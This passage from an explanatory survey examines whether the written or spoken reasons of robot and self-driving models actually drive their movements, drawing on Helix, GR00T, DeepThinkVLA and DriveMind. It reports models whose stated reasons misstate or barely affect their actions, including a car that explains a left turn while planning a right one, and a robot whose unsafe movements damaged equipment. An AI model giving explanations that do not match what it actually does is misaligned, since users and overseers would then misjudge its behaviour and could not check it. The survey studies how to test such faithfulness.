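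Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, studied how such programs fail. They used two frameworks, VoxPoser and Code as Policies, and eight language models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They ran each task 50 times for every model and level of detail in the instructions, and found four types of failure:

- **Nonsense:** The model adds text that the software cannot run, such as an explanation of the code, and the robot stops.
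- **Disorder:** The steps are in the wrong order, so that the gripper opens before it reaches the bin.
- **Infeasible:** The target lies beyond the arm's reach. The cameras cover a larger area than the arm, and nothing checks the coordinates before the model uses them.
- **Badpose:** The gripper arrives at the right place at the wrong angle and displaces or damages the object.

In a nonsense failure, the explanation itself can stop the robot. When the steps are out of order, anyone who reads the program can find the true cause. To recognise an unreachable target, the reader also needs to know the size of the workspace.

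A program can look entirely correct and still lead to a bad pose, because the motion-planning software treats the gripper and the object as single points. When the task was to open a wine bottle, the gripper consistently reached the area near the cap, but usually at a bad angle. Average success was 14% with the briefest instructions and 27% with the most detailed. A narrator working from the code could truthfully report that the robot had moved to the bottle cap, but could not explain why the bottle was still closed.

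The most detailed instructions included the limits of the workspace, and a model could then reply that the object was out of reach. Ying and colleagues counted that reply as a success.

They also tried returning the failed code to the model with a description of what had gone wrong and advice on how to fix it. Success rates rose by up to 35%. The new prompt gave the planner the cause of the failure, which it had had to guess after the missed can.

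### A language model that sends the motion targets itself

A program still depends on functions that someone else wrote, and a spoken command needs a learned policy to turn it into movement. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the learned policy and let a general-purpose language model choose every motion target for a simulated two-armed robot. They mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without training it further.

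At each turn, the model receives three camera views, the state of both arms and the text of the run so far. To move the arms, it calls a function with target positions, angles and gripper openings, plus a note giving the "current observation and reason for this motion". Software with no learned parts rejects invalid targets, plans a path to valid ones and carries out the motion. The next message includes how far the arms ended up from the target.

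Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time on average across 42 tasks with 50 attempts each. The best of the 40 trained policies on the benchmark's public ranking reached 19.34%, though without the extra task descriptions that Astra received. GPT-5.5 reached 0.88% with the same controls as Astra, so the result does not hold for language models in general.

Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the task. In a tile game, it correctly chose the tile that matched its opponent's, and for a sound reason, but it failed to place the tile and completed none of its 50 attempts. The best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. The researchers also tried Astra on real robots but stopped after unsafe movements damaged equipment.

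Removing the policy means that no network has to interpret the command. Hi Robot's "pick up one piece of lettuce" leaves the choice of grasp to a network whose computation nobody can read. Astra's log contains the target itself, so a reader can compare it with where the arm went. Planning software still chooses the path to the target, and it does not guarantee that the path is free of collisions. In one run, the arm knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block.

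The reason attached to the target may still be inaccurate. The function's definition lists the targets before the note. If the model fills them in that order, it writes the note after generating the targets, so the note can affect only later moves. Reasoning before the call may have shaped both, but the note might not report that reasoning accurately.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues reversed the signs of the coordinates without explaining the change. On its fifth call, Astra wrote that the wrist camera now showed the near edge of the table, "so the forward/back estimate was reversed". It commanded a move the arm could not make, corrected itself over several more calls and picked up the scissors.

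That note gives the camera image as the reason for the correction. But the change had also altered the function's description, which was available to the model from the start. The description now listed permitted heights of −1.565 to −0.7 metres instead of 0.7 to 1.565. The researchers acknowledge that these limits may have provided a cue, that the notes do not establish the internal mechanism, and that the model might have recovered without writing a diagnosis.

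Text in the prompt can change what Astra does. When the researchers added a written description of a correct solution from a different layout of the same task, success on matched tests fell from 22.9% to 12.9%. Astra's own notes could plausibly affect its actions too, especially late in a run, because the system keeps every note but only the two most recent sets of camera images. In a replacement test, researchers could change the diagnosis in the fifth note, leave the images and all other text unchanged, and compare the next targets. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results don't show whether the written diagnosis helped the robot find the scissors.

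## Robots whose speech and motion leave the network separately

An engineer can check what the planner sent to the arm by reading SayCan's labels, Hi Robot's commands or Astra's coordinates. Figure and NVIDIA have built models for humanoid robots in which the equivalent message is a vector, a list of numbers with no agreed meaning. A slow vision-language model computes the vector, and a fast motion network turns it into movement. Such a robot can talk if it has a speech output, but its sentences and movements then leave the model by different routes.

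### One time step in Helix

Figure's *Helix*, from February 2025, describes a simple version of this design. Figure and NVIDIA both call the slow network System 2 and the fast one System 1, after psychology's terms for slow and fast thinking. Suppose a robot running Helix stands at a table with an apple and a cup, and someone tells it to pick up the apple.

1. System 2 receives the command, a camera image, and the positions of the wrists and fingers. It runs seven to nine times a second.
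2. System 2 condenses what matters for the task into a single vector and updates a shared memory with it.
3. System 1 combines the latest vector with newer camera images and position readings. Two hundred times a second, it outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

System 1 therefore produces 22 to 29 sets of targets for each vector. If the apple rolls in the meantime, the hand can follow it, because System 1 has its own camera input. The command, however, can affect the hand only through the vector.

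These steps don't include speech because Figure describes no spoken output for Helix. An engineer could add it by having System 2 generate text as well as the vector, or by using a separate model for conversation, as Google DeepMind does with Gemini Robotics ER 2. Either way, System 1 would not receive the text unless the engineer also built a connection for it.

Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of human-operated robot movement, adjusting System 2 so that its vector helped System 1 reproduce the recorded actions. This training doesn't specifically push the vector to resemble a sentence. Another model wrote the text in the training data by watching each clip and supplying the instruction that might have led to it. These instructions name actions but give no reasons for them. If System 2 could speak, any reasons it gave would have to come mostly from its earlier training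 on internet data.

### Choices made below the level of language

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, extends the design to the whole body and adds a third network for balance and contact.

| Part of Helix 02 | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | The scene and the request | Vectors that encode goals |
| System 1 | System 2's vectors, head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, body position | Targets for every joint, 200 times a second |
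| System 0 | System 1's targets, joint positions, movement of the robot's base | Motor commands, 1,000 times a second |

Figure says that in one demonstration the robot closes a drawer with its hip because its hands are occupied. A talking robot would probably give the same explanation. But Figure also says that System 2 doesn't need to specify how the arms and legs work together, so System 1, which has no language output, may have selected the hip. If so, a System 2 that said "my hands were full" would be explaining a choice made in another network.

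Touch is a harder case because Figure lists the fingertip sensors, which detect forces as small as three grams, only among System 1's inputs. If the fingers tightened because a bottle had begun to slip, System 2 would have to infer the slip from camera images. Its explanation could easily be a guess, like the earlier remark about the slippery can.

The original Helix produces one numerical report on its own progress. Along with the joint targets, System 1 outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which helps the robot move from one behaviour to the next. If the robot read this estimate aloud, it would be reporting something that affects its actions, but it would not be explaining why it made any movement.

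Figure's newer version, Helix 2.5, makes the causes of a movement even harder to put into a sentence. According to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Figure tested the model on household chores in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. Pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised success from 8% to 56%, with the architecture and the task-specific data unchanged. A robot may therefore fold a towel a certain way because people in the recordings did, and its spoken reason would almost certainly omit that cause.

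### Where GR00T's motion network reads the language model

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the connection between the two networks in more detail. A vision-language model converts the instruction and the camera images into a set of vectors, including 64 for each image. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A language model normally chooses its next word after the last layer, but GR00T's motion network takes the vectors from the 12th. NVIDIA found that vectors from the middle of the stack made the robot faster and more successful than those from the end.

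The motion network generates 16 successive actions at a time. It starts from random numbers and refines them in four steps, each of which follows the rule

new draft = old draft + ¼ × V(φ, A, q).

Here φ is the set of vectors from the 12th layer, A is the current draft of the actions, and q is the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The network V computes the correction. It receives camera images and the instruction only through φ, and it does not receive the robot's spoken sentences at all.

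If this model spoke, it would have to compute its words in the layers after the 12th, past the point where the motion network reads. Those words could not affect the actions that the motion network was already generating from φ. They could affect later actions if a designer chose to have the software add them to the model's input, since they would then produce 12th-layer vectors of their own.

NVIDIA (2025) kept the arrangement in the next version, N1.5. NVIDIA (2026) advertises N1.7, released in April 2026, as an "open reasoning" model and says its vision-language part does the reasoning by breaking a task into steps. But the only outputs NVIDIA lists are action vectors, so the "reasoning" is an internal computation that gives users no text to check.

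The latest version, GR00T 2, has a different design. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes it as a "world action model" that other AI agents can operate through a programming interface. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that a single network predicts future camera images and movements together, while a separate reasoning model plans the task and checks progress. With the reasoning model directing the task, the robot assembled each of three toys in 97 to 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 without it.

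If a GR00T 2 robot talked, its words would presumably come from the reasoning model, which has a record of the skills it requested but not of how GR00T 2 computed the finger movements. The predicted images may be more informative, because an engineer could see what outcome the network predicted for its movement, such as a part sitting in its slot, and compare that with what happened. But the network generates the images and the movements together, so a match between them would not prove that the image guided the hand.

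### A common cause

Suppose an engineer adds a speech output to a robot of the Helix kind. Let h be System 2's internal state, which the observations o determine. The words z and the action a then follow

p(a, z | o) = p(a | h, o) × p(z | h).

For a robot that writes before it moves, the probability of an action is p(a | z, o), where z is the words. When speech and motion leave the network separately, it is p(a | o). The words then cannot influence the action, so a replacement test would find no effect however accurate they were.

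The words can still predict the action. In a made-up set of scenes, h encodes the apple as the target half the time and the cup the other half. The hand reaches for the encoded object 95% of the time, and the robot names the encoded object 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, speech and movement agree in

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

of the scenes. A person who hears "apple" can expect the hand to go to the apple 86% of the time, compared with 14% after hearing "cup". Someone standing next to the robot could reasonably rely on that. But if an experimenter changes the spoken word to "cup" in a scene where h encodes the apple, the hand still goes to the apple 95% of the time.

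A sentence generated from h can still report the wrong cause, because h contains many numbers and the motion network may use only some of them. Suppose one part of h encodes that the apple is edible and another that it is red, and the motion network has learned to rely on the colour. If the robot says "I reached for it because it is edible", it correctly reports something encoded in h but gives the wrong reason for the reach. An experimenter could find this out by offering the robot a green apple and a red ball and seeing which it reaches for.

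### Three wirings in driving models

In driving models, the link between written reasoning and motion depends heavily on what the path planner receives. OmniDrive's planner never receives the written reasoning, so the text is a side output, like the speech added to Helix above. Manalu and colleagues could not test OmniDrive.

ORION's planner works from an internal vector called a planning token. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model generates answers in three rounds, covering the scene, the important objects and the driving decision, and another component compresses this material into the token.

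NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence that links a manoeuvre to a cause, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A language model stores vectors for each word it reads or writes so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Alpamayo's path decoder attends to these stored vectors as well as to features of the camera images. Replacing "left" with "right" in the sentence therefore changes part of the decoder's direct input.

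| Model | What the planner receives | What an edit to the words can do |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | Nothing from the written reasoning | Nothing |
| ORION | A planning vector | Change the path by changing the vector |
| Alpamayo | Image features and the stored vectors for each word | Change the path directly, unless the decoder relies on the images |

A wiring diagram shows which parts of a network can influence which others, but not how much or in what way they do. ORION's words can reach its planner, but Nguyen and colleagues found that shuffling them barely changed their effect on the path. In that experiment, the planning vector therefore did not carry over the meaning of the sentences.

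A talking Helix would be structured like OmniDrive if System 2 finished its vector before it generated any words. It would be closer to ORION if System 2 generated the words first and then computed the vector from a context that included them.

Text can also be the action itself. The driving model AutoDrive-R2 writes the coordinates of its path as text, so this text is part of the control pathway. Manalu and colleagues excluded the model because they found no separate statement of its decision that they could edit without disrupting the coordinates. They could read the car's planned path from the coordinates, but they had no stated reason for that path that they could test.

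Alpamayo's wiring may soon matter outside cars. In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) presented the model as a way to guide robots through complex environments.

### The case for vectors

Speed is one good reason for designers to give up a readable message. A language model needs another pass through the network for each piece of text it generates, while a vector can come from a single pass. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks on a simulated benchmark, more than several specialised robot models, but took 18.56 seconds on average to decide on an action. System 1 in Helix would output about 3,700 sets of targets in that time.

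Vectors can also hold more detail than short commands. "Pick up the apple," for example, doesn't specify the angle of each finger. A four-word command from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can hold at most about 62 bits of information, while a vector of 1,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 16,000. These sizes are only illustrative, and a network may leave most of that capacity unused.

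In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that a written step such as "first complete subtask 1" is only a weak guide to the movement needed now, because it stays the same while the robot makes many different movements. They also argue that language conveys geometry and dynamics poorly. Pictures of the goal are more precise, but they show where the robot should end up instead of what it should do next, and they take a lot of computation to generate.

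These arguments are strong for finger movements and much weaker for the choices people usually ask about. A choice like "the apple, because it is the only food" fits easily into a sentence, and a robot doesn't need to make it 200 times a second. The written thinking in Gemini Robotics 1.5 improved performance on multistep tasks, so sentences can help at that level. A designer could give the motion network both a short written decision and a vector for the geometry, although the network might then learn to ignore the words.

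### Thoughts that another copy can use

Wu and colleagues kept the idea of reasoning before acting but replaced the sentences with vectors, which they call continuous thoughts. Their model generates several of these in sequence, so later thoughts can draw on earlier ones. It then converts them into a standard form, which it uses to generate a series of movements.

The researchers wanted these thoughts to be usable by others, as language is. During training, they pass the thoughts to a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. The second copy uses the thoughts to help predict the correct movements, and the model is penalized for the second copy's errors.

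On a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks, average success rose from 58% with the action model π0.5 to 64%. The gains came mostly from tasks with moved objects, where success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%, and tasks with a changed goal, where it rose from 24.8% to 37.1%. Success on steps of real tasks was also higher than with π0.5, by 40.4% on one robot and 26.3% on another.

This is good evidence that the method works. The check with the second copy is weaker evidence that the thoughts determine the movement, because the copy also receives the camera images and the instruction and could predict some movements without using the thoughts. Wu and colleagues removed some of the separate inputs that might have let the model bypass its thoughts, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. A direct test would replace the thoughts given to the copy with thoughts from a different scene and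 measure how much worse its predictions became. The copy is also closely related to the model that produced the thoughts, so its success is weak evidence that an unrelated model could use them.

The model's thoughts are vectors that it never decodes into text, so people cannot use them. A translator would have to learn from pairs of vectors and sentences. If annotators wrote the sentences while watching videos of the robot, the translator would learn to produce what an onlooker would say. It might do this very well, since the vectors also contain information about the scene.

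Two checks would help separate translation from commentary. The developers could train a second translator on only the camera images and the instruction. If its sentences were just as accurate, the first translator's accuracy would be no evidence that it had drawn any further information from the thoughts. They could also alter a thought until its translation changed from "reach for the apple" to "reach for the cup", then run the robot with the altered thought. If the translation were faithful, the hand should go to the cup.

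### Asking a robot what it is doing

A simpler experiment is to stop a robot in the middle of a reach, ask what it is doing, and compare the answer with the movement it was about to make. In a robot built like Helix, System 2 treats language as a command, so asking "What are you doing?" might change the vector and therefore the movement. An experimenter could avoid this by saving the inputs and asking a copy of the model while the original continued.

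Manalu and colleagues made a similar comparison with driving models, which state a manoeuvre without being asked. They selected scenes in which the written reasoning committed to going left or right, then checked which side the planned path ended on. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path matched its words in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, no better than chance, even though its decoder can attend to the words.

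Comparing speech with motion in this way can score answers to "what" but not "why". To test a "why" answer, an experimenter could record System 2's internal states while the robot reaches for the cup, then insert them while it reaches for the apple. If the hand and the spoken reason both switched to the cup, the inserted states would be a cause of both. If only the hand switched, the spoken reason must have come from something other than the states that moved the hand.

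## Models trained to write reasons before they move

If Helix spoke, its words could not reach the network that moved its hands. Some other vision-language-action models write out their reasoning first and then use it as one of the inputs for generating the movement, so their words could at least affect the motion. Roboticists call this embodied chain-of-thought reasoning. The models learn it from recorded demonstrations with added reasons, usually written by another model.

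### How the reasons get into the model

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They started from OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, and 60,000 demonstrations of people operating a robot arm. OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven tokens, the short units in which a language model generates text. With reasoning, it generates about 350 per movement.

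The text always restates the task first, then lists a plan, then gives the current subtask and the next small movement with a reason for each, and finally gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image. In one example, the model writes that the black bowl is to the right of the robot, so the robot should move right.

The people who operated the arm wrote none of this. Zawalski and colleagues generated it afterwards with a series of programs:

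1. A vision-language model describes the scene.
2. An object detector draws boxes around the objects.
3. A program reads the arm's recorded positions over the next four time steps and converts the motion into one of 729 phrases, such as "move left".
4. Two other models locate the gripper in the image.
5. Google's Gemini 1.0 receives the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases. It writes the plan and the subtasks, and briefly explains each subtask and movement.

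The reasoning raised the robot's average success rate from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera view and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A version that reasoned only about subtasks reached 48% with either view, so a large part of the gain came from the text about positions and movements.

The text also helped the researchers find faults. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its reasoning showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warned that such a model could deviate from its stated plan, but found that the reasoning often correlated strongly with the actions. This correlation is the result of an agreement test, which robot B would also pass even though it ignored its own sentence about the apple.

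Their correction experiment is better evidence. On tasks where the robot succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once per attempt with advice, such as where the screwdriver really was. ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. Success rose by 48%. Two models without written reasoning improved less when ChatGPT worked the same kind of advice into their instructions. The written reasoning can therefore change what this robot does, but the advice generally agreed with what the camera showed, so the experiment doesn't show which the robot would follow if the two conflicted.

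### What the training rewards

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe a more recent model of this kind. It splits the problem as in the earlier formula, with one probability for the words z given the observation o, and another for the action a given both. In the first stage of training, the model imitates annotated demonstrations. For each one, the quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is in essence

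loss = −log p(z | o) − log p(a | z, o).

The first term shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the annotator's text, and the second shrinks as it assigns a higher probability to the demonstrator's action. Neither term depends on what the model would do if the text were different.

Suppose robots A and B both give the annotated sentence a probability of 0.90 and the recorded action a probability of 0.95. With natural logarithms, each has a loss of 0.105 + 0.051 = 0.156. If someone changed the sentence, robot A would reach for the cup and robot B would not. The training data contain no changed sentences, so this difference does not affect the loss, and training does not favor robot A.

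The most that a network can reduce the second term, on average, by reading the words as well as the picture is

I(a; z | o),

the information that the words carry about the action beyond what the observation already provides. If the picture and the instruction settle what to do, this is zero. The bypass is also always available in DeepThinkVLA, because the picture, the instruction and the reasoning all feed the same action step, as *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes.

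Zawalski and colleagues' movement phrases are a partial exception, because they are derived from what the arm did next. If some operators went around a bottle on the left and others on the right, the network can learn which way a particular operator went from the phrase "move left", but not from the picture. Training therefore rewards the network for using the phrase. It gives much less reward for using the explanation next to it, because a clause about where the bowl stands adds little once the network has "move left". A robot could easily learn to follow the movement it states without using the reason it gives.

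*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi and several universities, tested each kind of text separately. Without any reasoning, a model succeeded on 19.0% of a set of hard simulated tasks. Adding descriptions of the movement raised success by 4.1 percentage points, and adding points along the planned path raised it by 4.8. Goals, plans, subtasks and explanations each lowered success slightly when used alone, but movement descriptions and explanations together raised it by 5.2. These figures measure the text's usefulness, not its faithfulness, but they fit the idea that a network gains more from movement descriptions than from explanations.

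In DeepThinkVLA's second training stage, the robot practises in simulation and receives a reward for completing the task. A small bonus keeps the written reasons in the right format, but no reward depends on their content. Yin and colleagues then changed how the simulated arm moved and measured how far success fell.

| Model | Fall in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 31.6 |
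| Reasoning learned by imitation | 32.0 |
| After reward training | 24.4 |
| After reward training, with the text masked | 27.7 |

Yin and colleagues concluded that reasoning learned only by imitation played no part in adapting to the change. The first two rows suggest this but don't prove it, since two models can do equally badly for different reasons. The last row is more informative. The robot did 3.3 points worse when the text was masked, so the text had become useful, but more than half of the improvement from reward training remained without it. Even useful text can affect actions in ways that don't match its meaning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found that edits to DeepThinkVLA's reasoning change its actions, but not in the intended direction.

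### Reasons written in hindsight

Zawalski and colleagues consider human annotation the gold standard but impractical for millions of robot steps, so their pipeline used Gemini to explain movements that had already happened. If an operator moved left out of habit, Gemini still had to give a reason, and it would probably have cited an object on that side. The training data for Helix and Hi Robot also came from models working backwards from recorded actions.

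Driving datasets can also hide the fact that their reasons were written in hindsight. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset called DriveMind from logs of real driving. They gave GPT-4.1 the camera images, facts about the scene and the path that the human driver went on to take, and asked it to explain the driver's decision. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to keep a predictive tone and not to mention the future path, so the explanations read as if the driver didn't yet know what would happen.

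People with driving experience reviewed about 5,000 of these explanations and rejected two. They checked whether the scene description was accurate, whether the logic held and whether the reasoning matched the driver's path. A skilful rationalisation would pass all three checks, so the low rejection rate doesn't show that the explanations gave the drivers' real reasons.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how hindsight affects the annotations. A model wrote reasons for driving decisions with or without access to the driver's future path, and people rated those reasons.

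| | Path shown to the annotator | Path hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons with severe hallucinations | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Preferred in a direct comparison | 24.0% | 60.5% |

In one example, the annotator that knew the path justified a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that was not in the scene. The quality of the reasons dropped most in scenes where the cause of the right decision was hard to work out, which are also the scenes where a passenger would most want an explanation.

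Hiding the driver's path from the annotator is only a partial remedy, since 29% of the reasons still contained severe hallucinations. It also means the annotator may argue for braking when the driver changed lanes, and a model trained on that example would learn to pair a reason for braking with a lane change. The raters could judge whether a reason fitted the scene, but not whether it was why the driver acted.

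Huang and colleagues' own solution is to have the model reason to a decision before showing it a set of possible paths, one of which closely matches the driver's. With no extra training, the model Qwen3-VL-8B picked that path 28.1% of the time when it saw the options from the start and 56.6% of the time when it had to decide first. Seeing the options early seems to harm the decision as well as the explanation.

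A robot trained on rationalisations can still give faithful reasons if it learns to act on what it writes. Even an invented road sign would then be a real cause of the turn. Reasons written in hindsight affect what the robot learns to say, but the training loss does not require it to act on them, so it is easy to train a robot that writes convincing reasons but moves for different ones.

### Leaving out the words at run time

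Writing 350 tokens before every movement is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to skip it. Their results also show how much the robot needs the written reasons. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tried several training methods on the same demonstrations. In one, called reasoning dropout, they removed the reasons from some training examples so that the model learned to act with or without them. In another, they first trained the model to write reasons, then trained it only on actions.

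| Version | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning in training | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Trained on reasons first, then on actions only | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout, with no text at run time | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full reasoning before each movement | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, a robot trained on written reasons but run without writing any (a method called reasoning dropout) did as well as one that wrote them out, so the benefit there came almost entirely from training. But on a real arm, the robot that wrote out its full reasoning scored 17 points higher than the one that used reasoning dropout.

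Chen and colleagues think the difference comes from the variety of tasks. The simulated benchmark has only 90 tasks, and each task's plan and object labels hardly vary, so the network can memorise them. The real-arm training data cover thousands of tasks. Without its text, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. A written object position or a remark about height could plausibly prevent such mistakes.

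Another experiment tested whether the text merely gives the network more time to compute. Models that generated meaningless filler tokens reached only 63 to 64% in simulation, less than with no reasoning at all. So the content of the reasons matters, at least during training. It doesn't always have to be correct, since the robot still succeeded with some sample passages that contained wrong or invented details.

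A robot that can manage without its written reasons may still follow them when they are there, just as a driver who knows the way home can take a wrong turn because the navigation system said to. Skipping the text tests only whether the robot needs it. To test whether the robot follows the text, researchers can change what it says and see if the robot's actions change too.

Newer systems are designed to act without writing out their reasons, which saves time. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* introduced a model called ERVLA and a collection of 978,743 annotated robot runs. ERVLA learns from written reasons but normally acts without writing any. It succeeded on 86.9% of a benchmark of altered tasks, compared with 70.8% for a version never trained on reasons. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) moves the reasoning into internal vectors.

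The Xiaomi team also tried the older design, in which text comes before the action. As they added more annotated data from other robots, its performance fell by up to 3.6 points on familiar tasks. They blame errors in the text that carry over into the actions. If they are right, the text did affect the actions, partly by making them worse. But noisy annotations might also have made the network worse in general, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

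ERVLA still has a switch that turns on written reasoning. A company could run the faster version without written reasoning and turn it on only when someone asks the robot why it did something. The robot would then be explaining its action after the fact, even though the model was trained on nearly a million examples that included written reasoning.

### DriveMind: driving as well without reasons or sight

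Song and colleagues built DriveMind to find out whether a car's written reasoning produces its planned path. It has about 50,000 samples from 61 kinds of driving situation, each of which keeps the sources of information separate. The model receives camera images and text describing the car's current motion, recent path and route. It then writes its reasoning, ending with a driving decision, and then plans a path for the next few seconds.

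The researchers trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, and removed a different part of the information from each. They tested the versions on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. One score, out of 100, compares the model's planned path with the human driver's over three seconds. The other comes from letting the model drive in a simulation where other traffic doesn't react to it.

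| Version | Match with the human driver | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Images, driving data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, but no speed, history or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| First version, with a contradictory decision swapped in | 92.39 | 92.17 |

Removing the reasoning or the camera images made no noticeable difference. A second model, based on LLaVA, showed the same pattern, scoring 92.22 in its full version and 93.03 without images or reasoning. These models had learned to continue the car's recent motion.

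The fall to 54.56 is large, but it is the weakest evidence about the words because most of it came from hiding the car's speed. Removing only the history lowered the score to 82.82, and removing the car's current motion as well lowered it to 57.70. Still images give little information about speed, so even a driver who reasoned perfectly would have trouble predicting a path without a speedometer.

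The last row shows the results of the replacement test. Song and colleagues replaced the final decision in the trained model's own reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue with the path. If the decision governed the path, the score should have dropped sharply. It fell by 0.17, compared with 0.20 when the images were replaced with a contradictory scene.

This is strong evidence that the stated decision had little influence on these paths. However, the rest of the reasoning still described the original scene, so the model could have relied on that part. The path may also have followed the new words in a few scenes, which might not show up in an average score.

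### Attention as evidence

Song and colleagues also examined the internal workings of a version that had received further reward training. When a model of this kind generates a token, it assigns a weight, called attention, to each earlier token and mixes their vectors in those proportions. They added up the weights the model assigned to each source while generating the planned path.

| Source | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
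|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| Speed, history and route | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Written reasoning | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |

They concluded that reasoning and planning were "almost entirely disconnected". The table alone doesn't support this, and the same numbers could be evidence that the reasoning mattered. About a fifth of the path's attention went to the reasoning, and in the early and middle layers more went to the reasoning than to the driving data.

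Attention shows which inputs a network drew information from, but not how that information affected its output. Even a weight of 2% could decide the steering, and a weight of 20% has no effect if the next layer discards the result. Long passages also receive more attention simply because they contain more tokens. Images could still influence the path indirectly despite a low weight, because the model had processed them while writing its reasoning. Song and colleagues describe attention as a correlational link. The swapped-decision experiment is much better evidence for their conclusion, because they changed the words and measured the path.

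### A mirrored history

Two further tests change the driving data but not the words. In the first, the researchers added a false sideways speed equal to a small share of the car's forward speed. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a 10% error implies a sideways shift of 3 metres after three seconds. At that setting, the model's planned endpoint moved by more than twice the distance that the error implied, and by 5.89 metres on average. GPT-4o, which was not trained on this data, also overreacted, but less.

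A planner should respond to its speed reading, so some shift is reasonable. In a more revealing second test, Song and colleagues kept the car's current motion and the images the same but mirrored its recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but the written reasoning did not. In every case they inspected, the reasoning correctly supported one direction and the plan went in the other.

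A passenger in such a car would read a sensible reason for turning left as the car turned right. The text described the road accurately but misstated the car's plan. OmniDrive's path also switched sides, but that adds no evidence about the role of written reasoning, because its planner never receives that reasoning.

### How far DriveMind generalises

The benchmark is the biggest problem. If a model can score 92.92 without cameras, the test hardly requires camera input, let alone reasoning about it. Most cars keep doing what they were doing a second ago, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the recent path predicts the human driver's path well in such data. About a third of their training samples were hard situations, such as turns and crossings full of pedestrians, but the models could still get a high average score by extending the recent path.

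The researchers also trained most of the models they tested. These models were fairly small, learned from reasons written in hindsight, and received the car's history as text. This setup makes it easy to learn a shortcut, a pattern that earns a good score without the intended reasoning. A company with more data, a harder test set or a different planner might get a different result. GPT-4o is only a weak check on whether the finding extends to other models, since it is an old general-purpose model not trained to drive.

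Reward training did not fix the problem in Song and colleagues' study. They rewarded accurate paths and properly formatted reasoning, but the score with reasoning stayed at 92.25. A model that skipped the imitation stage improved with rewards, but its score fell to 27.84 without the driving data. Because the rewards depended on the path and the format, a model could earn them just as well with the shortcut as with real reasoning.

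These objections limit how widely the result applies, but it still holds for the models tested. As trained, those models wrote fluent, mostly accurate reasons before every path, but the reasons had almost no effect on the path.

### When a task needs the words

One argument connecting these results is that training has to make a robot's decisions depend on its words only if the robot can't do the task well without them. If the observations contain enough information and the network can get from them to the action directly, a robot that ignores its words can perform as well as one that uses them.

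A network may need to write out its reasoning because the computation is too long to do in one pass. Chen and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that a model of fixed size cannot solve some arithmetic problems in one pass but can solve them by writing out the steps. In text-only models, dependence on written reasoning also tended to grow with the difficulty of the task. But most household tasks require knowledge, such as what a sponge is good for, rather than a long calculation. The failure of filler tokens to help also suggests that the robots in Chen and colleagues' tests did not lack computing steps.

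The words can also be necessary because they hold information that the robot can no longer get elsewhere. Suppose a robot sees a key in the left drawer, writes this down and closes the drawer. Its cameras now show two closed drawers, and it keeps no earlier images or other memory. When someone asks for the key, it has to use the note. Changing "left" to "right" would send it to the wrong drawer. If the system also stored the earlier image, the robot could find the key without the note, so we could no longer be sure that it used the note.

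A network has to use its text when the task requires it, but text that the task doesn't require may still influence the robot, as the corrected reasoning did in Zawalski and colleagues' experiment. Whether it does depends on the details of training.

A robot may need a passage it has written without needing every part of it. If a robot that has put away a key writes, "The key is in the left drawer, and I put it away because you like a tidy desk," only the first half helps it find the key later. An experimenter could replace the motive in the second half with any other, and the robot would still have no reason to open a different drawer.

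## Explanations built afterwards from records of the run

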